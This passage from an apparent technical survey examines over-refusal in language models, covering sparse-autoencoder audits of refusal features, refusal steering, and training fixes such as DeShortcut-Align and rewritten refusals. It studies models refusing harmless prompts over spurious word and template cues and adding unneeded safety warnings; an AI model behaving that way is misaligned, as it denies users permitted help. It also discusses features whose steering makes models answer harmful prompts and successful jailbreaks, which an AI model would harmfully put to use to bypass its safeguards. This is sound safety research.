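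The evidence so far supports using sparse features to suggest cues. It is much weaker on using them to control refusal precisely.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to copy a model's activation vector $x$ while using only a few features at a time. The encoder turns $x$ into a long list of feature activations $z$, and the decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

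$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j.$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each feature $j$ has a fixed direction $d_j$, which is a column of the decoder's weight matrix. Training minimizes the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$. Another version drops TopK and adds a sparsity penalty to the loss:

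$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j |z_j|.$$

The set of features is called a dictionary. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) used one with 32,768 features for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model whose activation vectors have 2,048 numbers. Only 50 features are active at any token.

The autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers interpret a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The website Neuronpedia publishes feature descriptions that a language model has written from such texts.

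To remove a feature, the auditor subtracts its contribution and lets the model continue from there:

$$x' = x - z_j d_j.$$

This keeps the reconstruction error $x-\hat{x}$, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not reconstruct. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* instead replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, which deletes the error. An auditor who uses this second method also needs to run the model with the unedited reconstruction, because deleting the error alone might change whether the model refuses.

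### The audit

1. Rank the features by how closely they go with refusal.
2. Read the words and prompts that activate the highest-ranked ones.
3. Sort these features into harm, topic, phrasing and refusal wording.
4. Remove each feature, and then whole groups, and see whether the model still refuses.
5. Do the same with random features.

**Ranking.** *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* scores each feature by

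$$\Delta_j = f_j(\text{refusal}) - f_j(\text{non-refusal}),$$

where $f_j$ is the share of prompts in a group on which feature $j$ is active. A feature that is active on 45 of 50 refused prompts and 5 of 50 answered ones scores 0.8. For over-refusal, both groups should consist of harmless prompts, so that harm can't explain the difference. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares harmful with harmless prompts instead and selects 75 features from 11,000 prompts. That ranking can turn up features of harm and of wording, but a feature can score well on it without affecting refusal.

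Several studies rank features by how closely their directions match the refusal direction. This ranking also favors features for any spurious cues that the refusal direction contains, and there may be many. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* derives one of its 11 directions by comparing XSTest's safe prompts, which sound alarming, with ordinary harmless ones. This direction still has a cosine similarity of 0.715 with the one for criminal requests.

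**Sorting.** Minimal pairs help here, and so does the position at which a feature is active.

| Group | Where the feature is active | Should it lead to refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Only on the harmful prompt of a minimal pair | Yes |
| Topic | On both prompts, at words about the subject | Only in combination with harm |
| Phrasing | On both prompts, and on unrelated requests with the same wording | No |
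| Refusal wording | Just before the answer, on whatever the model refuses | It is part of the refusal, not a reason for it |

Automatic sorting can discard the features most useful for finding spurious cues. *SAFER* (2025) audits a reward model by asking GPT-4o to rate each feature's relevance to safety, and keeps only those with the top rating. That makes sense for finding safety features, but a feature for "can you help me" would get a low rating and be dropped, even though an audit for spurious cues should find it.

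Auditing existing refusals requires removing features. If the model stops refusing once a feature is gone, that feature was contributing to the refusal. If the model starts refusing when the auditor adds a large amount of a feature, the feature can cause refusal, but it may never be that active on a real prompt. The auditor should also test removal on harmful prompts, because a feature whose removal stops every refusal isn't a spurious cue.

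Random features make a fair comparison only if they are active on the same prompts as the features being tested. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and removing an inactive feature does nothing. The auditor should also check that removing the random features changes the activations by a similar amount, for the same reason that a random mask in training needs a penalty of similar strength.

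### From harm features to refusal features

In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) collected features linked to refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, separately for seven categories of harmful request. They treated the features that appeared in every category, seven in Gemma and ten in Llama, as refusal features. They treated the others, such as features for violence or drugs, as harm features.

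Suppressing the harm features reduced the activity of the refusal features by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. Suppressing random features reduced it by only 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama, even though the random set was 100 times larger. This is good evidence that the harm features help activate the refusal features. An over-refusal audit would involve searching for topic or phrasing features that also help activate them.

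Yeo and colleagues also trained probes on the refusal features. They report that these probes generalize better than ordinary probes to attacks, which disguise harmful requests as harmless ones. For Llama, accuracy on the attacks was 66% with refusal features and 3% with raw activations. But they tested only attacks that had succeeded, and they counted a probe as right when it labeled these attacks harmless. One control probe scored 0% on plain harmful prompts and 100% on attacks, which is consistent with labeling everything harmless.

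The sparse probe was worse than the ordinary probe at detecting harm. It labeled about 34% of the successful attacks on Llama as harmful, while the ordinary probe labeled about 97%. A probe on refusal features appears to predict whether the model will refuse, so it helps explain why an attack worked but would be a poor way to detect one.

### Features that switch on when others are removed

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) looked for sets of features that the same two models needed in order to refuse. Across 861 harmful prompts, they found 110 such features in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. As a control, removing equal numbers of random active features stopped no refusals in Llama and five in Gemma.

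Of the features Prakash and colleagues found, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts that seemed to depend on them. When they left these inactive features out of the sets, the number of prompts on which removing the set stopped the refusal fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama, and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma. The researchers conclude that the model has dormant backup features, which become active when other features are removed.

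An auditor who removes features one at a time could wrongly conclude that none of them affects refusal, as with "kill" and "poison" in the weeds prompt. Step 4 therefore has to include removing features in groups.

In Llama, about 72% of the backup features became active at the marker that opens the text. This marker comes before the user's words, so the model's activations there are the same for every prompt. These features therefore aren't a second detector of harm, and were probably reacting to the intervention itself. They may still affect refusal, because later tokens can attend to that position.

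The feature descriptions also helped little. Most descriptions in both models were about programming or punctuation. When three people assigned features to categories of harm, their majority choice matched the label based on activations only 13.42% of the time. Part of the mismatch comes from a loose rule for those labels, which put a feature in a category if it activated at all on that category's prompts, so a punctuation feature would qualify for every category.

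### Reducing over-refusal with one feature

Deng, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Single Feature Tips the Balance*, took a more direct approach. They added the direction of one feature at a time to a model's activations and measured how often it then answered harmful prompts and refused harmless ones. They sorted the features by the result:

- "Harmful compliance" features made the model answer harmful prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, many of them were for symbols, special characters or text in other languages.
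- "Refusal trigger" features made it refuse harmless prompts. These were for political content, blame and other negative or sensitive topics.
- "Safe compliance" features kept both errors low. They had to do with sentence structure.

*Single Feature Tips the Balance* reports that adding one safe compliance feature reduced over-refusal while preserving safety and general ability, and that this worked better than earlier methods using dense directions such as the refusal direction.

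The refusal triggers are the more interesting result for an audit, because a topic that can push a model into refusing is a good candidate for a spurious cue. The auditor still has to show that the feature is active on real over-refusals and that removing it helps. The sentence-structure features are harder to interpret, since they might counteract a cue in the phrasing of requests or simply make the model less likely to refuse. Choosing the best of many features favors ones that did well by luck, so the features should be chosen on one set of prompts and tested on another. The test should include attacks as well as plain harmful requests, because a fix can leave ordinary refusals intact and still make the model easier to trick.

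### A feature that writes the first word

Kazei's November 2026 study traces an effect to one feature in the most detail, but it concerns refusals in which the model says it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. Kazei did not test whether safety refusals work the same way.

Qwen3-1.7B refused 147 of 784 questions, nearly always with an opening like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Several features correlated with these refusals. Feature 2191 was active on all the refusals and on 49% of the wrong answers, and its direction pushed the model toward the word "as". Another feature, for apologies, was active on 97% of the refusals.

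Kazei then pushed the model's activations along each feature's direction just before the answer began, using questions the model had answered wrongly. Pushing along feature 2191 changed the most likely first word to a refusal opener on all 30 questions. Equally strong pushes along the apology feature produced no apologies. The two features had looked about equally relevant in the activation data, so distinguishing them required an intervention.

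Changing the first word turned only about a third of the replies into real refusals. The rest began with "As of" and then answered anyway. Starting the reply with the opener, without changing the activations, led to about the same share of refusals. The feature therefore controls how a reply opens but has little effect on what follows. An audit that measured only the first word, or the refusal score $F$, would have greatly overstated the feature's effect.

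Kazei also says that the direction found by a probe works through feature 2191. The evidence is that pushing along either the probe direction or the feature's direction produces the same openers, even though the two are quite different (cosine similarity at most 0.25). A stricter test would remove the feature's component from the probe direction and check whether the push still works.

### What steering costs

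Amplifying a refusal feature can affect a model's other abilities, which means the feature contains more than refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found this effect when they held one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, at a high value on every prompt. The first two columns give the percentage of WildGuard's prompts that the model refused, and the last two give its accuracy on general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

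| Method | Unsafe refused | Safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature amplified | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature amplified more | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The researchers found no refusals of test questions, so refusals did not cause the lower accuracy. Amplifying a feature for philosophy could lower accuracy even more, so the harm seems to come from forcing any feature to a high value rather than from anything specific to refusal. Llama-3.1-8B also lost accuracy, falling from 68.0% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 78.9% to 60.7% on GSM8K. The table for that model lists a 60.65% refusal rate on XSTest's safe prompts, but this is probably a copying error because it is identical to the model's GSM8K score and isn't a possible share of 250 prompts.

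In *REINS*, Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) report similar trouble with disguised harmful prompts. Existing methods that steer along a single direction either were too weak to produce refusals or looked safe only because the model's output had collapsed. Their method amplifies refusal features and suppresses features for continuing with the harmful answer, and they report that it largely preserves general ability.

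### Are sparse features more precise than a dense direction?

The main argument for intervening on sparse features is that they are localized, meaning that they change refusal while disturbing the rest of the model less than a dense direction does. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested this in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They weakened refusal with each method, changing the activations by the same amount, and compared how often the model then gave a coherent harmful answer. By this measure, the method that produces more of these answers is more localized.

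The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, as the rate for sparse features minus the rate for the dense direction, in percentage points.

| Dense method | Small change | Medium change | Large change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied at every layer | +9 | +10 | +7 |
| Applied at the same layer as the features | −3 | −6 | −29 |
| Same layer, limited to the features' directions | −1 | −4 | −20 |

When the researchers changed both at the same layer, the dense direction had more effect than the sparse features in every comparison, and all the differences except the −1 are statistically significant. Sparse features look more efficient in the first row because the researchers changed them at one layer but spread the dense change over the whole model, which made it weaker at any one layer.

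Sparse features had a much larger lead on two other models. On Llama-3.1-8B the lead was 30 to 38 points, and on Gemma-2-27B the features had more effect with less than half the change. Luo and colleagues used only the every-layer baseline for these models, which had been misleading on Gemma-2-9B. On Llama, that baseline hardly worked at any strength. They consider this a real property of the model, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also found that Llama responded poorly to removing a dense direction. However, Yeo and colleagues treated dense steering as the upper bound for feature methods on the same Llama model. Until someone runs the same-layer comparison there, the lead is weak evidence about localization.

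Luo and colleagues also ran the opposite test on Gemma-2-9B, strengthening refusal and aiming to reduce harmful answers from 91% to 30% of prompts. The dense direction achieved this with a loss of 3 points on GSM8K, while amplifying sparse features lowered the score by 19 points. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' results.

Their other checks are useful for any audit:

- Removing any one feature had almost no effect. The feature most closely linked to refusal raised harmful answers to at most 4%.
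- Removing a large random set hardly changed refusal but cut accuracy on GSM8K from 70% to 38%. Refusal rates alone would have made this look harmless.
- On Gemma-2-2B, one automatic judge counted 48% of answers as harmful after a large removal, and a stricter judge counted under 1%. Accuracy on GSM8K had collapsed too, so much of the apparent effect was probably damage to the model.

The first result suggests that most refusals depend on many features together. It doesn't contradict Deng and colleagues, because they added a feature's direction, while Luo and colleagues removed a feature's natural activity.

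### Three ways to misread a feature

Kazei's dictionary accounted for only half of the variance in the activations it was meant to reconstruct, so a cue in the other half would affect the model without appearing in any feature. The refusal direction is also hard to rebuild from features. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) combined the 64 features of Gemma-2-2B that responded most to harmful prompts. The best combination had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, which means it captured about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Removing this partial copy weakened refusal about as much as removing the real direction, but adding it to harmless prompts produced refusals only about half the time. If an auditor removes every suspicious feature and the model still refuses, the cause may be in the reconstruction error, the part of the activations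 that the features miss.

**A feature can absorb a signal that occurs with it.** Suppose the word "kill" adds two orthogonal unit vectors to the activations, $v$ for violence in general and $u$ for the word itself. A dictionary can represent them with two features, each with an activation of 1, for a total sparsity penalty of 2. It can also use one "kill" feature that points along $v+u$, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$. This reproduces the activations equally well with a penalty of only about 1.41, so training favors it. The general violence feature then stays inactive whenever "kill" appears.

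An auditor who removes the "kill" feature now also removes the signal for violence. If the model then stops refusing, it will seem to have refused because of the word, even if it relied on the violence. Replacing the word in the prompt avoids this problem, as long as the request stays equally harmful.

Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, reduced absorption by replacing 30% of the tokens at random while training the autoencoder, which breaks up groups of words that usually occur together. On Gemma-2-2B, the absorption score (higher is better) rose from 90.8 to 94.6 for the dictionary with the fewest active features, but fell slightly for the two dictionaries with the most. Probes on sparse features still did worse than probes on raw activations on unfamiliar data.

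**Fine-tuning changes when a feature is active.** Many public dictionaries are trained on base models, which have had no chat or safety training, and auditors then apply them to chat models. Galichin and colleagues found that such a dictionary still reconstructs the chat model's activations fairly well, with 7 to 8 percentage points more unexplained variance. But the features were active on different inputs, a change they call feature drift. In Gemma-2-2B, only five of the 64 features that responded most to harmful prompts before chat training were still in the top 64 afterwards.

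The two models also received prompts in different formats, since base models have no chat template. Fine-tuning may therefore not explain the whole difference. Whatever the cause, a description written from the base model's activations can be wrong for the chat model, so auditors should read examples from the model they are auditing.

Drift can also help identify learned cues. A feature is a strong candidate if it starts responding to harmless prompts only after safety fine-tuning, and those are the prompts the model now refuses.

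Results also depend on which dictionary the auditor uses. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features, so an auditor should repeat an important result with a second dictionary.

### Sparse features inside the training loss

We found no studies that use sparse features in a refusal training loss, but some papers use them in general preference training. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds constraints on features to the training objective. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) trains an adapter that steers features, and *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from feature directions. None of these methods marks a feature as a bad reason to refuse.

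A penalty that did so could follow the occlusion penalty for words, with features in their place:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{mix}} + \frac{\lambda}{|B|}\sum_{x\in B}\Big[F\big(h\big) - F\big(h-\textstyle\sum_{j\in C(x)} z_j d_j\big)\Big]^2.$$

Here $h$ is the activation vector for prompt $x$ at the autoencoder's layer, $F(h)$ is the refusal score when the model continues from $h$, and $C(x)$ is the set of features marked as cues in that prompt. This penalty adds only one more pass through the layers above the autoencoder and, like the penalty on words, needs no second derivatives.

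A penalty on features might cover more cues than a penalty on words, because one feature for sexual content could cover "hug", "cuddle" and many phrases that nobody would think to list. As with words, a feature has to pass the removal test before the developer marks it, and the developer should mark a topic feature only in harmless prompts.

Training could defeat this penalty by changing the activations so that the autoencoder no longer detects the cue. The features in $C(x)$ would become inactive and the penalty would fall to zero, even though the model still used the cue. Freezing all the layers up to and including the autoencoder's prevents this, because training then can't change the activations at that layer for any given prompt. The model still represents the cue there, and training can only change how the later layers use it.

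With freezing, the penalty comes too late if the earlier layers have already turned the cue into a signal for refusal. The later layers might also get the cue from the reconstruction error, which the penalty doesn't cover. The developer would still need the swap tests and a random control, as with a penalty on words. Penalizing words is simpler, so this method would have to outperform it.

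## Using attributions to change the training data

Instead of penalizing a spurious cue, a developer can change the training examples so that the cue no longer predicts refusal. For example, they can add harmless prompts that contain "kill", paired with helpful answers.

The linear model from the discussion of explanation penalties shows how this works. In that model the cue matched the label in 95% of training prompts and got a weight of 0.70. If the cue matches the label in a share $q$ of the prompts, and $\rho = 2q-1$, the weights without any penalty are

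$$w_c = \frac{0.4\rho}{1-0.6\rho^2}, \qquad w_h = 1-\rho\,w_c.$$

Suppose the developer adjusts the mixture until the cue matches the label 70% of the time, as it did in the prompts users sent. The cue's weight falls to 0.18 and the balloon question scores $-0.75$, so the model answers it. The model is right on 88% of users' prompts, the same as with a penalty of $\lambda=1$, and there is no $\lambda$ to tune. At $q=50\%$ the cue gets no weight, which is as bad as hiding it, so a developer can add too many of these examples as well as too few.

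Xue and colleagues made harmless prompts by sanitizing harmful ones. Liu and colleagues' proposed method, DeShortcut-Align, uses attribution to choose which words its harmless prompts must contain. It handles template cues separately.

### Scoring the words

Liu and colleagues work with reasoning models. For each harmful training prompt, they find a refusal that the model gives in three formats: the bare request, the request in the ordinary chat template, and the request in that template with an instruction to reason first. They then mask one token $x_i$ of the request at a time and measure how much the refusal's probability changes. In format $m$, the token sensitivity score is

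$$\text{TSS}_m(x_i)=\Big|\,\bar{\ell}\big(\tilde{X}_m^{(i)}\big)-\bar{\ell}\big(X_m\big)\Big|, \qquad \bar{\ell}(X)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{t\in A}\log p_t(X).$$

$X_m$ is the full prompt, and $\tilde{X}_m^{(i)}$ is the same prompt with token $i$ masked. $A$ is the set of token positions in the final answer, and $p_t(X)$ is the probability the model gives to the refusal's token at position $t$, given the prompt $X$, the model's written reasoning and the earlier answer tokens. If masking a word lowers the average log-probability from $-0.2$ to $-0.5$, the word scores 0.3. The final score is the average over the three formats.

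This is token removal with a different target, so it also misses redundant cues, like "kill" and "poison" in the weeds prompt. The new target adds two problems. First, because the formula takes an absolute value, a word that makes refusal less likely can score as high as one that makes it more likely. Second, the formula doesn't subtract the probability of a compliant answer, so a word can score high just because the refusal mentions it. If the refusal mentions insider trading, masking "insider" in the prompt makes that text less likely, whether or not the word affected the decision to refuse.

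The reasoning also stays fixed. It often already contains a sentence such as "I should refuse", and in that case much of the word's influence on the decision comes through the reasoning, which the score doesn't measure.

According to the paper's pseudocode, the scores come from the model before safety training. The 7B model refused only 1.7% of harmless test prompts then. Its scores can suggest which words safety training might turn into cues, but they can't show which words actually became cues. Scoring the model again after safety training would be a better test.

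### Writing harmless prompts around the words

Liu and colleagues take the 15 highest-scoring tokens from each harmful prompt, or half of the tokens if the prompt has fewer than 30. They give GPT-4o these tokens and the original prompt, and it writes a harmless request of similar length that contains all the tokens. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, then writes a helpful answer to the request. A human expert judged 98.7% of the checked requests to be harmless.

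In one example, the harmful prompt asks for insider trading information. The high-scoring tokens include "unpublished", "knowledge", "prices" and "Begin", and the fragments "priv" from "privy" and "falls" from "windfalls". GPT-4o turned these into a request about presenting unpublished research at an academic conference, where the fragments reappear in different words, as "privately held data" and "economic falls". Most of the tokens don't sound dangerous. They could be the unexpected cues that attribution is meant to find, or they could be noise, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

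Supervised training used 1,000 harmful prompts and 627 of these harmless ones. Reinforcement learning on the 7B model used 400 and 220.

### Template cues first, word cues later

Liu and colleagues added a remedy for template cues because of how the model behaved during ordinary reinforcement learning. In the first 40 steps, the reward, over-refusal, and the template gap all rose quickly. The template gap is how much better the model blocks harmful prompts with the chat template than without it. Between steps 40 and 100, the gap narrowed but over-refusal kept rising. After that, the reward was close to its maximum and the size of the training loss dropped sharply. They took this to mean that the model learned the template first and sensitive words next, then stopped improving because of gradient starvation.

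The first phase is fairly good evidence of a template cue. The second is harder to interpret, because a model that was becoming more likely to refuse any prompt would also refuse more harmless prompts and show less difference between formats.

The drop in the loss is weak evidence for gradient starvation. In group relative policy optimization, the advantages in each group add up to zero. Two answers might have advantages of $+1$ and $-1$, which cancel in the loss but still make the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The loss can therefore be near zero when the gradient is large. Measuring the gradient would be more informative.

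Liu and colleagues also tested more directly whether the model was reacting to particular words. For each of 150 harmful prompts, they wrote a harmless partner around the same high-scoring tokens. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the 7B model blocked 98.7% of the harmful prompts and refused 94.7% of their partners, so intent barely affected its decisions. But it also refused 94% of the harmless prompts from FalseReject, another over-refusal benchmark, which was not built around those tokens, so a general readiness to refuse may explain much of the result. After training with their method, the model still blocked 98.0% of the harmful prompts but refused only 32.7% of the partners.

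### Training with the template hidden

Consistency training aims to make a model give the same decision when an irrelevant part of the input changes. Here the irrelevant part is the template. Liu and colleagues run each harmful example twice, once normally and once with an attention mask that stops the model from reading the template tokens. For supervised training the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y\mid X)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(y\mid X_{\text{cf}}),$$

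where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $X_{\text{cf}}$ is the prompt with its template hidden, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The second term doesn't compare the model's two outputs with each other. It trains the model to give the same refusal without the template, so it works much like adding template-free copies of the harmful examples. Unlike the gradient penalties described earlier, it needs no second derivatives.

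In reinforcement learning, the model first writes an answer with the template visible. If a judge scores that answer above 0.8, training also makes it more likely with the template hidden. The judge gives 0, 0.5 or 1, so only answers with full marks qualify. To keep this term from swamping the reward, the program compares the sizes of the two losses,

$$r=\frac{\lambda\,|\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}|}{|\mathcal{L}_{\text{pg}}|+\epsilon},$$

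where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cf}}$ is the template-hidden loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pg}}$ is the loss from the reward. If $r$ exceeds 10, the program shrinks $\lambda$ until it equals 10. At $r=50$, for example, it divides $\lambda$ by five. The limit doesn't apply when the reward loss is below 0.001, which is most likely to happen late in training.

### Results on three models

Each entry below gives the percentage after ordinary safety training, then with DeShortcut-Align. The harmless prompts are 100 each from XSTest, OKTest and FalseReject. The harmful prompts come from three benchmarks. The last column is calculated from the paper's average block rate and template gap.

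| Model | Training | Harmless refused | Harmful blocked, with template | Harmful blocked, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Supervised | 48.7 → 33.7 | 90.2 → 86.1 | 77.4 → 82.5 |
| 7B | Reinforcement | 74.3 → 31.0 | 99.9 → 97.1 | 93.4 → 93.4 |
| 14B | Supervised | 45.0 → 22.7 | 95.4 → 88.6 | 87.8 → 84.7 |
| 14B | Reinforcement | 42.3 → 20.3 | 99.5 → 95.0 | 87.9 → 91.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 43.0 → 27.7 | 94.8 → 88.1 | 79.0 → 75.2 |
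| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement | 34.0 → 18.7 | 99.6 → 98.3 | 86.1 → 92.9 |

Over-refusal fell in every row, by 15 to 43 points. On the two larger models, it stayed well above its level before safety training, which was 1.7% for the 7B model and 3.0% for the 14B model. The share of harmful prompts blocked in the normal format also fell, by 1 to 7 points. This drop was larger with supervised training than with reinforcement learning on all three models.

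Some of the remaining over-refusal may come from the reward. The judge gives a helpful answer only half marks unless it also acknowledges that the request could look risky, which may have encouraged the model to add unwarranted safety warnings. The evaluation counts answers with such warnings as refusals.

The template results are less impressive than they look in the paper, which reports the gap between performance with and without the template. That gap can also shrink because the model gets worse with the template. Supervised training on the 7B model cut the gap from 12.8 points to 3.6, a 72% reduction, but about four of those nine points came from worse performance with the template. So did nearly all of the improvement under reinforcement learning on the same model. Supervised training left the 14B and Qwen3-4B models blocking fewer harmful prompts without a template than before. On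 Qwen3-4B, the gap fell only from 15.8 points to 12.9. That model had a gap of 13.8 points before safety training, so most of the gap can't come from a cue that this training taught.

The cleanest result comes from the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, which Liu and colleagues trained with three random seeds. On average, over-refusal fell from 34.1% to 27.9%, while the share of harmful prompts the model blocked stayed at 85% with the template and rose from 61.5% to 73.3% without it.

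### What each part contributed

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model with only the harmless prompts and with only the template-hidden loss:

| Training | Harmless refused | Harmful blocked, with template | Harmful blocked, no template |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Supervised* | | | |
| Ordinary | 48.7 | 90.2 | 77.4 |
| Harmless prompts only | 28.0 | 85.9 | 71.5 |
| Hidden template only | 48.0 | 91.1 | 86.2 |
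| Both | 33.7 | 86.1 | 82.5 |
| *Reinforcement* | | | |
| Ordinary | 74.3 | 99.9 | 93.4 |
| Harmless prompts only | 28.7 | 98.4 | 85.5 |
| Hidden template only | 70.0 | 99.3 | 96.6 |
| Both | 31.0 | 97.1 | 93.4 |

Adding the harmless prompts reduced over-refusal but made the model depend more on the template, as one would expect if weakening one cue leads training to use another. Hiding the template during training protected the model when the template was missing, but adding the template-hidden loss to the harmless prompts raised over-refusal by almost six points under supervised training. This may be because supervised training hides the template only on harmful examples, so every example without a template trains the model to refuse. Hiding it on some harmless examples too might fix this.

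### Did the harmless prompts need attribution?

To see whether the choice of words mattered, Liu and colleagues built four sets of harmless prompts that differed only in how they picked the tokens. They trained the 7B model on each, without the template-hidden loss:

| How the tokens were chosen | Harmless refused | Harmful blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No harmless prompts added | 48.7 | 90.2 |
| At random | 35.3 | 80.2 |
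| Gradient times input | 34.3 | 80.1 |
| Attention weights | 32.7 | 85.3 |
| Token sensitivity score | 28.0 | 85.9 |

Using random tokens gave about two thirds of the reduction in over-refusal. The remaining difference, 35.3% versus 28.0%, is 22 of 300 prompts, slightly under two standard errors. Most of the gain therefore came from adding harmless prompts of this kind, and attribution's contribution is uncertain.

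The random condition also overlaps with the real method. For a short prompt, every method picks half of the tokens, so a random choice includes, on average, half of the highest-scoring ones. GPT-4o is also given the original harmful prompt each time and told to write something that looks sensitive, so the random set consists of alarming but harmless requests. A set of ordinary harmless requests would have been a useful further control, especially as the ordinary model appears to have been trained on harmful prompts alone.

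Attribution made a clearer difference to safety. The model trained using the sensitivity score blocked 85.9% of harmful prompts, while the model trained around random tokens blocked 80.2%. Most of the difference is on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, where the rates were 76.0% and 62.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that prompts built around random tokens are less coherent. But attention weights preserved nearly as much safety as the sensitivity score, so the evidence doesn't favor their particular score.

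It also doesn't look very robust. Masking two tokens at a time instead of one gave 33.3% over-refusal and blocked 79.7% of harmful prompts, about the same as random choice. The scores for one- and two-token masks ought to be similar, though single-token masking may be much more precise. Every figure also comes from one training run. On Qwen3-1.7B, over-refusal varied by less than 1.5 points between seeds, but the share of harmful prompts blocked varied by up to four points, so the safety figures are less certain.

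STAR-1, an earlier method that uses a curated set of about 1,000 examples, refused 35.0% of harmless prompts and blocked 90.7% of harmful ones. The full supervised version of DeShortcut-Align refused 33.7% and blocked 86.1%. Without the template, DeShortcut-Align blocked more harmful prompts than STAR-1, at 82.5% compared with 75.3%.

A developer could reasonably start by adding harmless rewrites of the harmful prompts to the training data, without using attribution. Attribution is worth adding if the trained model then refuses more harmful prompts at the same over-refusal rate, when the two methods are compared over several training runs with equal numbers of examples.

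### Removing the stock refusal

Changing the answers in the training data can also weaken a cue, even if nobody knows what the cue is. Kim and Kim kept the harmful prompts and rewrote only the refusals. The table gives the percentage of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training on each version. The prompts in XSTest and OKTest are harmless, and those in AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct are harmful.

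| Training answers to harmful prompts | XSTest | OKTest | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| Stock refusal only | 48 | 44 | 3 | 2 |
| One of 15 refusals, then reasons | 55 | 55 | 2 | 2 |
| Reasons, then stock refusal | 60 | 54 | 2 | 4 |
| Reasons only | 71 | 60 | 2 | 6 |
| Reasons only, naming the request | 80 | 72 | 4 | 5 |

Removing the stock refusal raised the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 39% to 71%. Naming the request in the reasons, such as by writing "Counterfeiting money is illegal" instead of "This kind of behavior is illegal", raised it to 80%. The model also answered a few more harmful prompts. On four benchmarks that include jailbreaks, it answered an average of 20% of prompts when trained on reasons only and 21% when trained on the stock refusal as well.

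The pattern held for Mistral, Gemma and Qwen models, for models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and with up to eight times as many safety examples. The length of the reasons doesn't explain it, because when Kim and Kim cut them to a single sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, a model trained on them still answered many more harmless prompts than one trained on stock refusals.

Liu and colleagues' simplified model of training suggests why this works. If every harmful prompt has the same target $Y$, a model can predict that target from a cue alone. With squared error, the smallest loss a constant prediction can reach is

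$$\min_c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(c-Y)^2\big]=\text{Var}(Y),$$

which is zero when all the refusals are identical, so gradient starvation sets in once the model has learned the cue. If the answers differ from prompt to prompt, some error remains until the model uses more of the request. To write that counterfeiting is illegal, it has to recognize that the user asked about counterfeiting. Recognizing the topic is still not the same as recognizing harmful intent, so this argument explains only part of the improvement.

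Kim and Kim also used attribution to check what had changed. They blanked out one token at a time and measured how this changed the entropy of the model's prediction for the first word of its answer, meaning how spread out the probabilities were. They inspected the results for 79 XSTest prompts and classed the attributions as meaningful for 99% of them after reasons-only training and 9% after training with the stock refusal. This is weaker evidence than the refusal rates. People decided which words were meaningful, so the check measures how plausible the attributions look. A change in entropy also doesn't show whether a word made the model more likely to refuse.

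A model trained on reasons alone may never tell the user plainly that it won't help. Putting the stock refusal at the end of the answer makes this clear and still gets about two thirds of the improvement on XSTest. This requires editing only the training answers, so it is probably the easiest remedy to try first.

### Separating the prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues found that refusal spreads between prompts that affect the model's weights in similar ways. Their remedy, contrastive refinement, makes these effects less similar before the model learns to refuse.

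The contrastive stage uses 250 harmless but alarming prompts from XSTest and 500 toxic prompts from another dataset. Lu and colleagues train the model so that its activations at a middle layer are similar for prompts from the same group and different for prompts from different groups. They use circle loss, which in its standard form is

$$\mathcal{L}=\log\Big[1+\sum_j e^{\gamma[s_n^j+m]_+(s_n^j-m)}\sum_i e^{-\gamma[1+m-s_p^i]_+(s_p^i-1+m)}\Big].$$

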